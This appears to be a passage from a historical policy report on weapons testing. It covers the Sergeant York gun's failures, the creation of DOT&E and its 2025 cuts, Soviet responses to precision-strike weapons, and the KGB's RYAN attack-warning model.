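In the first of these tests, which ended in May 1985, the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications tested. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant. GAO's figures show that reliability was poor in this test and in the operational test that followed.

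| Measure | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, power and actuation system | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 |
| Share of time ready for use | 90% | 64% at best; about 33% counting waits for supplies and paperwork |
| Average repair time | 0.5 to 1 hour | 2 hours |

The operational test, from April to June 1985, compared a friendly force's losses when the York protected it with its losses when the Vulcan did. To pass, the York had to reduce losses by 27 to 36%. The Army's experimentation centre thought 51 half-hour trials were too few, so it also examined more than 1,200 opportunities the York had to engage aircraft, and concluded that the gun was ineffective. The Army's operational test agency dropped the trials in which aircraft had posed no threat and concluded that the gun had met the standard. Army headquarters then called it significantly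 better than the Vulcan. The Pentagon told GAO that these were parts of one evaluation and that the later assessments used better data.

The Pentagon's new independent testing office, DOT&E, reviewed the same data and disagreed with Army headquarters. It found that the York was only marginally better than the Vulcan and did not adequately protect the force. Helicopters could stay beyond the gun's range and still hit the troops. Weinberger accepted this assessment and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. The Army had spent $1.8 billion and planned to spend another $3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985). That was about $28 million for each gun delivered, including development.

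Two stories about the York are better known than these results. In one, a prototype at a demonstration swung its cannon towards a stand full of visiting officers. In the other, the radar mistook a latrine's ventilation fan for a target. GAO's account of the tests includes neither story, but it records radar trouble and failures to identify some incoming objects correctly, with the details classified. The stories may have some basis, but even if true, they describe isolated faults in early guns. The case against the York rests on its poor reliability and on the helicopters it could not reach.

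The Army deliberately planned less testing than usual and abandoned one planned test. It did not field the gun before testing was finished, although it had ordered nearly a quarter of the planned number. The Soviet helicopter threat was the reason for the programme and probably for some of the hurry. But GAO's evidence on why the Army kept buying the gun after poor results mostly concerns prices, schedules and misplaced confidence in proven parts. The York was hardly an offset technology, since the Army assembled it from existing equipment to fill a gap.

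Other weapons had similar problems. GAO found in 1985 that all five major weapons it reviewed, including the F/A-18 fighter and the B-1B bomber, had gone into production with too little operational testing. The Navy later had to make expensive changes to F/A-18s it had already bought.

### The 1983 law

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office, in September 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which Representative Donald Norcross also signed, traces the law to the York's test failures and to the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. But the York's decisive tests came in 1985. In 1983, Congress could know that the Army was buying the gun before finding out whether it worked and had given up on a reliability test. The York was therefore a reason for the law because of how the Army bought it.

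The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the nomination, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. The director reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress, so a bad result does not have to pass through the service that wants the weapon. The armed services still run the operational tests, but DOT&E approves the test plans and evaluates the results for programmes under its oversight.

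Before full production, the director must report on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The report need not be favourable, although GAO's 1986 summary of the law can be read that way. JSTARS went into full production after a poor one. The law therefore forces officials to find out about a weapon's problems, and tell Congress, before they commit to buying it in large numbers.

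The law would probably not have stopped the Army from ordering its first 146 Yorks, because it applies to full production and not to smaller early batches. GAO identified this weakness in 1986 and recommended that accelerated programmes identify major shortcomings before initial production.

In 1986 Congress also required live-fire testing, after a dispute over the Army's Bradley armoured vehicle. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about its performance, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The defence secretary can waive full live-fire tests by certifying to Congress that they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

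Many newer programmes fall outside the strictest rules. By February 2026 DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the faster "middle tier". GAO suggested in June 2026 that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office approved 87 individual test plans that year and rejected one. It judged 16 of the 26 test efforts it assessed to be adequate, six partly adequate and four inadequate. One reason for the shortfalls was that some systems went to the forces early without operational testing. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, it found only four (36%) fully effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. Eleven systems are too few to establish a decline. More importantly, the office lacked the data to make a full assessment in 10 of its 28 system reports, which is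 the situation the 1983 law was meant to prevent.

### Does independent testing delay weapons?

In ordering the 2025 cuts to DOT&E, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that some of the office's work was redundant and affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025)). *After DOT&E* (Jones, 2025) also presents the reorganisation as a chance to reduce bureaucratic friction and align testing better with speed and innovation.

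Some evidence supports this view. A December 2025 GAO report found that testing problems were one reason the Pentagon had not achieved its goal of developing weapons rapidly, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Testing also delayed the York, because the Pentagon postponed the third batch to wait for results and Ford had to stretch out its deliveries.

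The York's first big delay came when it lost its first year's production money, partly because officials had so little data on the gun that they struggled to justify its budget. The loss added 17 months to the schedule. By the time the program was cancelled, the Army expected to have its first unit ready in March 1987, 41 months late. That was still about ten years after the program began, compared with an average of nearly 12 for seven other Army weapons, so the accelerated plan would have saved some time if the gun had worked.

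A better comparison is the Multiple Launch Rocket System, which the Army bought under a similar accelerated plan. That plan included a final operational test of production units before the decision on full-scale production. The rocket launcher entered service in just over six years, only four months late. GAO cautioned that it was a much simpler weapon, with no radar and no moving targets to hit. This one case can't show that testing saves time, but it does show that a fast programme can include an operational test.

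Long schedules also predate the 1983 law. The seven Army weapons in GAO's comparison were mostly developed before it, and took about as long as the current major programmes that GAO examined in 2025. The samples are not directly comparable, but they give little reason to think that independent testing is the main cause of slow procurement.

In a December 2025 report, GAO recommended addressing slow testing by starting it earlier, involving testers in a programme's planning, testing in repeated rounds and asking users for feedback throughout. GAO says the Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had acted on none of them by August 2026.

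### The cut of May 2025

Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025 reduced DOT&E to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. The size of the cut depends on the starting count. Press reports described a cut of about half, from 94 people to 46. GAO found that authorised civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). However, the posts listed by area in a table in the same GAO report add up to only 89 before the order. The table also shows that the office had grown back to 45 civilian posts by January 2026.

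Hegseth said the change would save $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross objected that by May 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to justify it. Former officials disagreed about the likely harm. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025). Others said the cut could speed up the fielding of weapons at the risk of losing independent oversight (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

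The order ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to those data for about two months. Some of the remaining officers had to cover fields outside their expertise, and there were gaps in areas such as electronic warfare.

The number of programmes under oversight also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the reduction came from cancelled or merged programmes, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny. But the office also dropped operational testing of the Army's new rifle, according to POGO, even though the M16's failures had helped lead to the office's creation.

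In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon also ended public access to DOT&E's annual reports. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The law requires an unclassified version of the annual report, and the withdrawn reports were all unclassified. When POGO published its own copies, it found that the Pentagon had removed the links to the reports but that the files were still on its website as of 17 August.

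Congress had already responded with section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legally required work, including contracts with outside research centres. Warren and Norcross argued in August 2026 that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. POGO (2026) reported that by mid-September the House had passed the next year's defence bill but the Senate had not.

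### Testing AI with a smaller office

Five months before the cut, DOT&E had issued its first detailed rules for testing AI, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Testers must have test data that the developers never see, including situations unlike those in the training data. They must also test the AI together with its operators and the rest of the weapon, and keep evaluating it after it enters service because its behaviour may change.

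These rules exclude generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The manual says the Pentagon will add them when test methods mature. Until then, it has no operational testing procedure for some of the fastest-moving AI.

The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), one of the Pentagon research office's guides to developmental testing, warns that AI components can perform unpredictably in situations nobody has tested. This unpredictability is a strong reason for realistic trials, but DOT&E now has fewer people to oversee them. The office's 2025 annual report said that measuring the risks of AI required more expertise in software and data analysis, and that it planned to study the gaps left by recent workforce cuts. A 2026 instruction told Pentagon officials to remove testing "blockers" to the use of AI.

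### A safeguard that one country can adopt alone

In 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, the United States created an independent weapons testing office without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. It did not need to verify Soviet testing, because its own office would first benefit American soldiers and taxpayers. Cancelling the York left the Army with the ageing Vulcan, but the testing office had found the York only marginally better, so the country gave up little protection and avoided spending another $3 billion.

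In the two-rival example, officials field a weapon early if they underestimate the chance that it will fail. Independent testing can correct that mistake whatever the rival does. But it can't remove the incentive to race when officials estimate the risk accurately, because a government that believes being first is worth the risk can field the weapon despite a bad test report. The York was an easier case, since Weinberger had little reason to rush out a gun that barely improved on the old one.

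A government can also easily weaken a safeguard it adopted on its own. Hegseth's memo left the 1983 law in force but removed most of the civilian posts in the office that carries it out. An arms agreement would have given a foreign government grounds to object, but this safeguard had to be defended by members of Congress, auditors and outside critics.

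## How the Soviet military answered precision weapons

Soviet officers took Assault Breaker more seriously than the American services that declined to buy it. From the late 1970s they argued in newspapers, journals and books that accurate conventional weapons were changing war as deeply as nuclear weapons had in the 1950s. If an offset strategy pushes the other side into a race, the effect should be visible in the Soviet Union, because it had a huge arms industry, a General Staff eager for new weapons and a leadership that could tell factories what to make.

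The published record needs careful reading because the Soviet military hid its own programmes and wrote at length about foreign ones. A Soviet article on NATO's plans might be a report, a warning or a disguised proposal. FitzGerald (1986), in *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, treated many such articles as clues to Soviet intentions. That is a reasonable way to study Soviet ideas, but the articles are weak evidence of what Soviet factories produced.

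### Marshal Ogarkov's argument

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, made the case most insistently. He began by arguing that by the early 1980s both sides had so many nuclear weapons, based in so many ways, that neither could destroy the other's in one strike. The side that was struck would always have enough left to do "unacceptable damage", a phrase he borrowed from the former American defence secretary Robert McNamara. He also thought that any limited use of nuclear weapons would lead to the use of all of them. He was more careful about conventional war, writing only that it "could" become nuclear. FitzGerald infers from this contrast that he thought a conventional war might stay conventional.

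Ogarkov also believed that conventional weapons were becoming strong enough to decide such a war. In 1984 he said that new conventional weapons would be at least ten times as destructive, bringing them close to weapons of mass destruction (Watts, *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, 2011). Soviet planners had built their campaigns around the front, a formation about the size of a Western army group. Ogarkov argued that weapons now reached so far beyond a front's area that the main operation of a future war would cover a whole theatre. His 1982 description of this operation gave the strategic nuclear forces a substantial influence on the war, but his 1985 description left them out, as FitzGerald showed in *Marshal Ogarkov on the Modern Theater Operation*.

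Other officers made similar claims. Major General V. Makarevskiy wrote in 1980 that the new weapons could take over many tasks once reserved for tactical nuclear weapons, and in 1984 Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact commander, compared the destructive force of the two. A 1986 article in the army newspaper *Red Star*, cited in FitzGerald's *Marshal Ogarkov and the New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (1987), added that precision weapons would not contaminate ground the attacker's own troops had to cross, and that they made surprise easier because they needed no ranging shots. But Kulikov also predicted in 1984 that a new world war would end in nuclear catastrophe whatever weapons began it, so the high command did not fully share Ogarkov's view.

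The comparison with nuclear weapons is plausible for particular jobs, such as halting a tank column or closing an airfield. But it greatly overstated what the United States could do in 1984, since Assault Breaker's best result was five hits on five parked tanks. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, by Dima Adamsky, cites American specialists who said that Soviet analysts studying the tests greatly overestimated American capabilities. Overestimating a rival's readiness gives officials more reason to hurry.

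### The reconnaissance-strike complex

The main concept in Soviet writings on precision weapons was the reconnaissance-strike complex, a set of sensors, computers and precision weapons linked so closely that they can hit a target soon after finding it. *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (Vego, 1990) lists four components: an automated reconnaissance and guidance system, a mobile ground control centre, an accurate weapon, and equipment that fixes the complex's own position. Soviet writers often used Assault Breaker as an example, and its Pave Mover radar, ground station and missile largely fitted this pattern.

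The reconnaissance-strike complex mainly saved time. An army attacking a distant target used to look for it twice, once when planning the attack and again just before firing. The delay between detection and firing gave tanks time to move away. The complex sent data from the first sighting straight to the weapon, so nobody needed to look again.

Vego stresses that a commander would assemble a complex for one task rather than keep it as a permanent unit. The same radar or missile battery could belong to several complexes at once. This made the Soviet effort hard to measure from outside, because an intelligence agency could count launchers but not the links between them.

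Soviet writers distinguished the reconnaissance-strike complex from the reconnaissance-fire complex, which worked in the same way but used guns and rocket launchers against targets that lay close to the front line and mattered to a single battle. The reconnaissance-strike complex used missiles and aircraft to reach reserves and headquarters much deeper in enemy territory. A division that linked its scouts to its artillery could hope to hit targets up to about 50 kilometres away, and an army or a front, which also had missiles and aircraft, up to about 300.

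Each side credited the other with the idea. The Soviet military dictionary defined the complex as a "foreign term", and Soviet journals attributed it to the American armed forces. Adamsky reports that American specialists regarded it as a Soviet invention with no Western equivalent. Both had some reason to, since the United States built the parts first, while Soviet theorists saw more clearly what the parts could do together. By Vego's account, the Soviet Navy had also developed something similar when it planned to combine submarines, bombers and missile-armed ships against American aircraft carriers.

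### Minutes instead of hours

In 1985 Major General I. Vorob'yev wrote in *Red Star* that Assault Breaker would need six to ten minutes to find and destroy a target, and that systems of this kind cut engagement times by a factor of 10 to 15. If both figures refer to the same process, it had previously taken one to two and a half hours. A column driving at 20 kilometres an hour covers at least 20 kilometres in that time, but only two to three in six to ten minutes. Vorob'yev concluded that troops had to be able to move out from under a strike, or protect themselves in some other way, within those few minutes.

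Vorob'yev estimated that a precision weapon system could go from the first radar sweep to the explosion in six to ten minutes. Soviet command was far slower, and he recalled that a regiment in the Second World War often had three or four days to prepare an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, judged in *Soviet Responses to FOFA* (1987) that Soviet officers might worry less about NATO's plan to attack follow-on forces than about weapons that acted faster than their own commanders could decide. Soviet planners were trying to match a speed that the United States had not reached, since nobody had fielded the system Vorob'yev described and his estimate assumed that all 11 steps in the sequence would work.

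### The responses to FOFA

The most visible response was a propaganda campaign. From 1982, and more strongly after NATO adopted FOFA in 1984, Soviet newspapers called the plan aggressive, expensive and a step towards nuclear war. They told Europeans it would cost them $30 billion, mostly for American weapons, and endanger talks on reducing forces in Central Europe. OTA thought the campaign aimed to divide the United States from its allies and delay the new weapons, and that it also justified further military spending at home. FOFA was still a smaller political issue in Moscow than arms control or the American plan for missile defence.

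One of the campaign's arguments, made by a commentator in *Moscow News* in 1984, was that nobody could tell a conventional cruise missile from a nuclear one in flight, so a country under attack would have to reply with nuclear weapons. The first part was true, since radar does not show what a warhead contains. The conclusion was much weaker, and Soviet officers were themselves writing about how to fight through large conventional strikes. But a government that expects a surprise nuclear attack might assume that an incoming missile is nuclear, and the KGB was then running a programme called RYAN to look for signs of such an attack.

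If NATO could destroy the follow-on forces on the roads, the Soviet army could respond by putting more of its strength in the first echelon at the front. It could move extra divisions forward before a war, but NATO would probably notice and have more time to prepare. It could also strengthen the divisions already there, which it was equipping with new tanks, artillery, helicopters and anti-tank weapons. One British observer thought in 1984 that Moscow already relied much less on its follow-on forces, just as NATO was preparing to spend heavily on attacking them.

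A related idea was the operational maneuver group, a strong armoured force that would enter the battle early and drive deep into NATO's rear. By mixing with NATO's troops, the group would make it harder for NATO to use nuclear weapons, and it could overrun precision weapons and command posts. The Soviet army introduced these groups in its Zapad-81 exercise, three years before NATO adopted FOFA, so the plan itself cannot have prompted them.

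Soviet officers recommended camouflage, decoys, smoke, stronger air defence and wider spacing for the troops who still had to come up from the rear. These measures were cheap and needed no advanced electronics, but dispersing and hiding troops would have slowed their advance, achieving part of what NATO wanted.

Soviet writers proposed automated command and more initiative for junior officers to make decisions faster. The two proposals were in tension because automation could give higher headquarters more control over the battle, while initiative meant letting platoon, company and battalion commanders act without waiting for orders. Soviet training taught soldiers fixed drills, and initiative had usually meant choosing the right one. Military journals now also praised *smekalka*, or improvising when no drill applied. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted that officers from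 a society that often penalised initiative would change quickly.

The most dangerous response was a plan to strike first. Vorob'yev called for attacks on NATO's precision weapons before they could fire. By 1987 Soviet forces were preparing to do this with what they already had, by linking scouts and target centres to a group of weapons on call. This created an acute security dilemma, because the plan gave both sides a reason to fire early in a crisis. NATO risked losing its launchers if it waited, and the Warsaw Pact risked losing its tanks.

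### Did the Soviet Union race?

Western estimates of Soviet defence spending do not look like those of an arms race. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* summarised a joint report that the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave Congress in March 1986. The agencies estimated that Soviet defence spending grew by about 2% a year from 1974 to 1985, half the rate of the previous decade, and that weapons purchases grew even more slowly. Wallace's definition of an arms race treats growth of 4 to 5% a year as normal.

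| Weapons procurement | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, CIA and DIA | 1975–1981 | about 1% |
| Soviet, CIA | 1982–1984 | about 1% |
| Soviet, DIA | 1982–1984 | 3–4% |
| American, congressional subcommittee staff | 1981–1985 | 13% |

Purchases that grow 13% a year rise by about 63% in four years, compared with 4% at a 1% rate and 17% at the DIA's highest rate. The American figure may include inflation, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Mather reported in *N.A.T.O. finds Soviet defence budget low* that, according to a confidential NATO study, total Soviet defence spending had grown by 2 to 2.5% a year or slightly less since 1976.

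These estimates were uncertain and politically awkward. *Soviet Arms Procurement Was Flat for 6 Years, Two Agencies Now Agree* (Guidry, 1985) reported that the DIA had accepted the CIA's picture for 1977 to 1983, but the agencies were still far apart on 1983. The CIA put that year's increase at 1 to 2% and the DIA at 5 to 8%, mainly because they disagreed about when new missiles, submarines and interceptor aircraft would enter production. The CIA (1985) also complained that looking only at slow growth was too narrow, because Soviet defence spending still exceeded American spending. Growth later picked up a little, and the agencies estimated it at about 3% in 1988, in line with the previous several years (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*).

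The slowdown began between 1974 and 1976, before Brown and Perry had started their offset programmes. Perry's argument to Congress in 1978 relied on a decade of rapid Soviet growth that had already ended, though the CIA did not yet know it. The causes remain unclear. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders may have thought the threat manageable and their purchases sufficient. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) pointed to the economy, whose growth had fallen from 4% a year in 1966–75 to 2.3% in 1976–80. At its earlier rate of growth, defence spending would have reached nearly 20% of national output by the mid-1980s. But the CIA found little evidence that the leadership had chosen the slowdown for this reason, and noted that the missile forces were already at the end of a major modernisation.

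These totals don't rule out a race in precision weapons alone, because a budget can stay flat while spending shifts heavily from one kind of weapon to another. The equipment that reached the troops is better evidence of whether such a race took place.

### What reached the forces

The Soviet army received more accurate missiles. The SS-21 replaced older, inaccurate short-range missiles, and the longer-range SS-23, or Oka, was meant to replace the Scud until a 1987 treaty required the SS-23's elimination. The army also bought self-propelled guns that fired faster, a rocket launcher with a range of 40 kilometres, and warheads that scattered bomblets or spread an explosive cloud. These artillery weapons mostly killed by covering an area, and they made reconnaissance-fire complexes possible without the expensive guided munitions that the American approach depended on.

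Command equipment was the weak point. The first Soviet military computers were too large and heavy for the front. Their successors, copies of an IBM series, had reached divisions by the late 1970s, and many artillery and missile command posts used smaller machines. Vego reports that Soviet manufacturers guaranteed their minicomputers for only 200 hours without error. East German machines ran for about 500 hours without error, and the best in the world for 20,000 to 40,000. If 200 hours was also the average time between faults, a network of ten such computers would have had a fault about every 20 hours.

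A reconnaissance-strike complex needs fast, reliable links between sensor, commander and weapon, which the Soviet forces lacked. They had few links between different computer systems and had at first moved data between large machines on punched cards and magnetic tape. Spare parts and repair shops were scarce. Vego also expected resistance to smaller, dispersed machines, because the specialists who ran the large computer centres would lose control over them.

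More money might not have solved these problems quickly. The CIA calculated that military purchases already took more than a quarter of Soviet machinery output, and that the burden was especially heavy in precision machine tools and electronic components. The Pentagon could draw on a large commercial electronics industry, as Perry had told Congress, but the Soviet military had to compete for components with the civilian factories that its future weapons depended on.

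The Soviet military changed its organisation faster than its equipment. The historian Glantz (2014) writes in *Reagan and the Soviet Union* that by 1984 Ogarkov had set up four high commands to run theatre-wide operations, two new army corps built for deep manoeuvre, and more air assault units. The forces practised the new ideas in a series of exercises from 1980, and Zapad-83 trained troops for a war in which both sides had precision weapons. In Afghanistan, Soviet forces understood the value of linking reconnaissance to fire but managed it only in a few local operations. Ogarkov conceded in the mid-1980s that the military did not have enough of the new weapons.

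### Ogarkov's removal

On 6 September 1984 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev replaced Ogarkov as chief of the General Staff. Western observers disagreed about whether Ogarkov had been demoted. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) reported that one defence analyst thought he had been promoted to wartime command of the forces facing NATO. A month later the newspaper's *Ogarkov truly demoted, Western observers say* (1984) reported that other Western experts took confirmation of the new post as proof of a demotion. When Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov died that December, Time noted that Ogarkov's name was in the tenth of 17 rows of signatures under the official obituary. Glantz still considers the posting logical, since Ogarkov had helped create the command, which was very important. But Ogarkov had lost his say over budgets and doctrine for the armed forces as a whole, and Adamsky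 describes his later influence as extremely limited.

The reasons for Ogarkov's removal are also disputed. According to the CIA, he had pressed too aggressively for more military spending, during a debate that had run since the late 1970s. The Independent's obituary likewise linked his removal to a leadership that had come to see the defence budget as a social burden. Adamsky puts more weight on a bitter quarrel with Ustinov, who wanted the General Staff firmly under his ministry. Ogarkov had opposed the intervention in Afghanistan, and the two men also disagreed about what to buy.

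Many Western analysts believed that Ogarkov lost his post because he championed new technology. FitzGerald found no sign of a dispute about technology in Soviet military writing, and Ustinov had also called for attention to future weapons. But published articles would probably not reveal an argument about money, so FitzGerald's finding is compatible with the CIA's account. Ogarkov's colleagues could have agreed that precision weapons mattered and still refused to pay for them at the pace he wanted.

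At a conference in June 1983, Ustinov criticised officers who applied ideas before anyone had debated them enough or tested them in practice, while Ogarkov complained about bureaucracy. Ustinov's single remark about research and training doesn't prove a conflict over weapons testing, but it shows that a minister who faced the offset directly could still ask in public for more time.

After becoming leader in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev put investment into civilian machine building, partly to close the gap in the technology that future weapons would need, and sought arms agreements to limit the threat in the meantime. Some senior military theorists supported him for that reason. Others in the armed forces and the defence industry thought his policies harmed their interests.

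### Provoked, or already under way?

Soviet officials said their reconnaissance-strike complexes were a direct response to FOFA. OTA was not convinced, because the complexes also fitted into wider Soviet planning for a war with NATO. Adamsky describes two overlapping discussions in the Soviet military. One began in the mid-1970s, before the new Western doctrines existed, and was about how microelectronics, lasers and automated control would change war. The other began in the late 1970s and was about how to defeat American and NATO plans for deep attack. He thinks the full Soviet theory depended on both.

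The Soviet response had older roots. Soviet commanders developed a theory of deep operations in the 1930s. Ogarkov called for the early adoption of new weapons in 1971 and wrote an encyclopedia article on deep operations in 1976. The Soviet military was also looking for a way to fight without nuclear weapons, which would have made accurate conventional weapons attractive whatever Perry did.

Adamsky's dates show that Soviet theory did not simply copy the Western doctrines of 1982 and 1984, but they do not rule out the influence of Western weapons, since the Pentagon's research programme on precision strike dates from 1973. Soviet theorists drew on American tests, and their military intelligence warned in 1978 that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise. On this evidence, the American offset probably made Soviet thinking more urgent and more specific, but did not start it. Glantz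 adds that Pershing II missiles and the American missile defence plan were also central to the Soviet argument about Ogarkov's reforms, so precision weapons were only part of the pressure.

The Soviet Union had an incentive to race. Its theorists assumed that both sides would get the new weapons at about the same rate, and that whichever side put the concept into practice faster and more widely would gain superiority. The political leadership mostly did not act on this reasoning, because the economy was slowing, the electronics industry was weak and the marshal who argued for it had made enemies.

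It is much harder to tell whether Soviet designers cut tests than whether the Sergeant York or V-22 programs did, because the Soviet Union had no public auditor like GAO. The Soviet military tried out the new ideas over several years in the exercises of the early 1980s, but exercises mainly test organisation, and the generals who judged the results had an interest in them. The forces did use computers with serious defects. But a manufacturer that guaranteed its machines for only 200 hours evidently knew about the problem, so the forces seem to have used them more for lack of anything better than because they rushed testing.

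Rivalry best explains the Soviet plan to strike NATO's precision weapons before they could fire. The plan needed little money and no new technology, and Soviet forces could adopt it without waiting for the weapons their own theory required.

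## Soviet warning and retaliation systems in the early 1980s

The Soviet plan to strike NATO's precision weapons first was meant for conventional war. In the same years, Soviet leaders worried about a sudden nuclear attack that would destroy their missiles and kill the people who could order a reply. Three systems grew out of that worry. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the RYAN programme to predict such an attack. The Oko satellites watched for American missile launches. Perimeter was a network for ordering retaliation even if the leaders in Moscow were dead. All three were responses to nuclear missiles far more than to Assault Breaker or any other conventional precision weapon.

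### Pershing II and the time to decide

Soviet fears centred on the Pershing II, an accurate American nuclear missile that NATO began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983 to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates how much warning Moscow could expect. Before the 1980s, radars on the Soviet border could detect missiles from the United States about 13 minutes before they landed, and missiles from submarines 5 to 15 minutes before. New radars and satellites raised these figures to about 30 minutes and a little over 15. Soviet planners then calculated that a Pershing II could reach Moscow about 8 minutes after they detected it, which was less warning than they had of missiles from the United States before the improvements.

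That calculation overestimated the range of the Pershing II, which could travel 1,800 kilometres and could not reach Moscow from its planned sites. Warsaw Pact sources credited it with a range of 2,500 kilometres, an accuracy of 30 metres and a warhead that could burrow into the ground. A missile with those capabilities would have threatened the bunkers from which Soviet leaders would order retaliation.

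The board thought the leaders would usually have ten minutes at most to confer, agree and issue orders, and that no more than three people could authorise a launch. Some of those people were old and ill. Three successive Soviet leaders, Leonid Brezhnev, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, died between November 1982 and March 1985. If the leaders had failed to act, the missiles would probably have stayed in their silos.

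According to Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Soviet officials also feared that accurate new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, could destroy most of their arsenal while President Reagan's planned missile defence stopped the rest. The Soviet navy had started preparing for a surprise attack before Reagan announced the missile defence plan in March 1983. In May 1981 it ordered submarines under repair to be ready to launch within 48 hours instead of eight days. Lower-ranking naval officials thought this unrealistic because it would strain maintenance.

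### How RYAN kept score

RYAN, an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", combined a computer model with a worldwide search for signs of war. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date. State planners supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. KGB specialists reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War.

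The model combined all this into one score, Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and wanted 70 as a safety margin. At 40 it would consider the country dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score was 45.

A ratio of this kind can fall even when Soviet power does not. If the score starts at 60 and Soviet power stays the same, a one-third rise in American power lowers it to 45, and a further 12.5% rise lowers it to 40. American growth therefore registered as danger to the Soviet Union, whatever the growth was for.

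KGB analysts also made their most important assumption in advance, which was that the United States might attack if it gained overall superiority. A low score was therefore evidence of an American opportunity to attack, but not of an intention to do so. Nobody could check the thresholds against experience, because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear attack on another nuclear power.

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, reportedly received results once a month. Most of its members had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that they found a numerical score reassuringly scientific. But the board could not tell how much the score influenced them, and it found no evidence of war plans tied to the score. It also repeated a claim, from a source that remains secret, that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. That claim went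 untested, since the last score the board gives is 45.

### How the reporting rules skewed RYAN

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told senior officers that the Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. He set up a special institute to organise the search for evidence. Its staff asked for more time, but he wanted instructions ready for KGB offices abroad by November. Some officers in the field thought the short deadlines had produced badly designed instructions.

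In February 1983 the KGB sent a standing assignment to its London office and others in NATO countries. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer count seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, including checking blood bank stocks and watching the heads of churches and banks. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) gave a much longer list of signs, such as full parking lots at the White House and the mass slaughter of livestock.

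None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed that an attack was close. They reported what they could find anyway, usually without naming the source. Moscow praised a report on a local campaign for blood donors as especially interesting. In March 1984 London sent a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The leaders' anxiety led to more reports, which made them more anxious.

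An invented example shows why the missing sources mattered. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given fortnight is 1 in 10,000, and blood drives take place before every attack but also in half of all ordinary fortnights. A report of a blood drive then doubles the chance, to about 2 in 10,000. Ten independent and equally informative signs raise it to about 9%, but ten reports that all go back to one newspaper story leave it at about 2 in 10,000. An analyst in Moscow who did not know the sources could not tell these two cases apart.

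The fortnightly reporting rule could have corrected this. If officers had reliably reported that there was no blood drive, no slaughter and no evacuation, headquarters would have had good evidence that nothing was happening. But officers in London often missed the deadline and reported selectively.

East German records suggest that the search for warning signs was far from complete. The Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986) found that East Germany's secret police covered 226 of the 292 signs on the list and had no reliable way to check on American strategic nuclear forces. The officers had not yet settled which signs were the most telling or how to use computers. One of the new signs they proposed would have treated calm as a warning, if Western intelligence services were trying to keep up their normal routine when other events should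 have made them busier.

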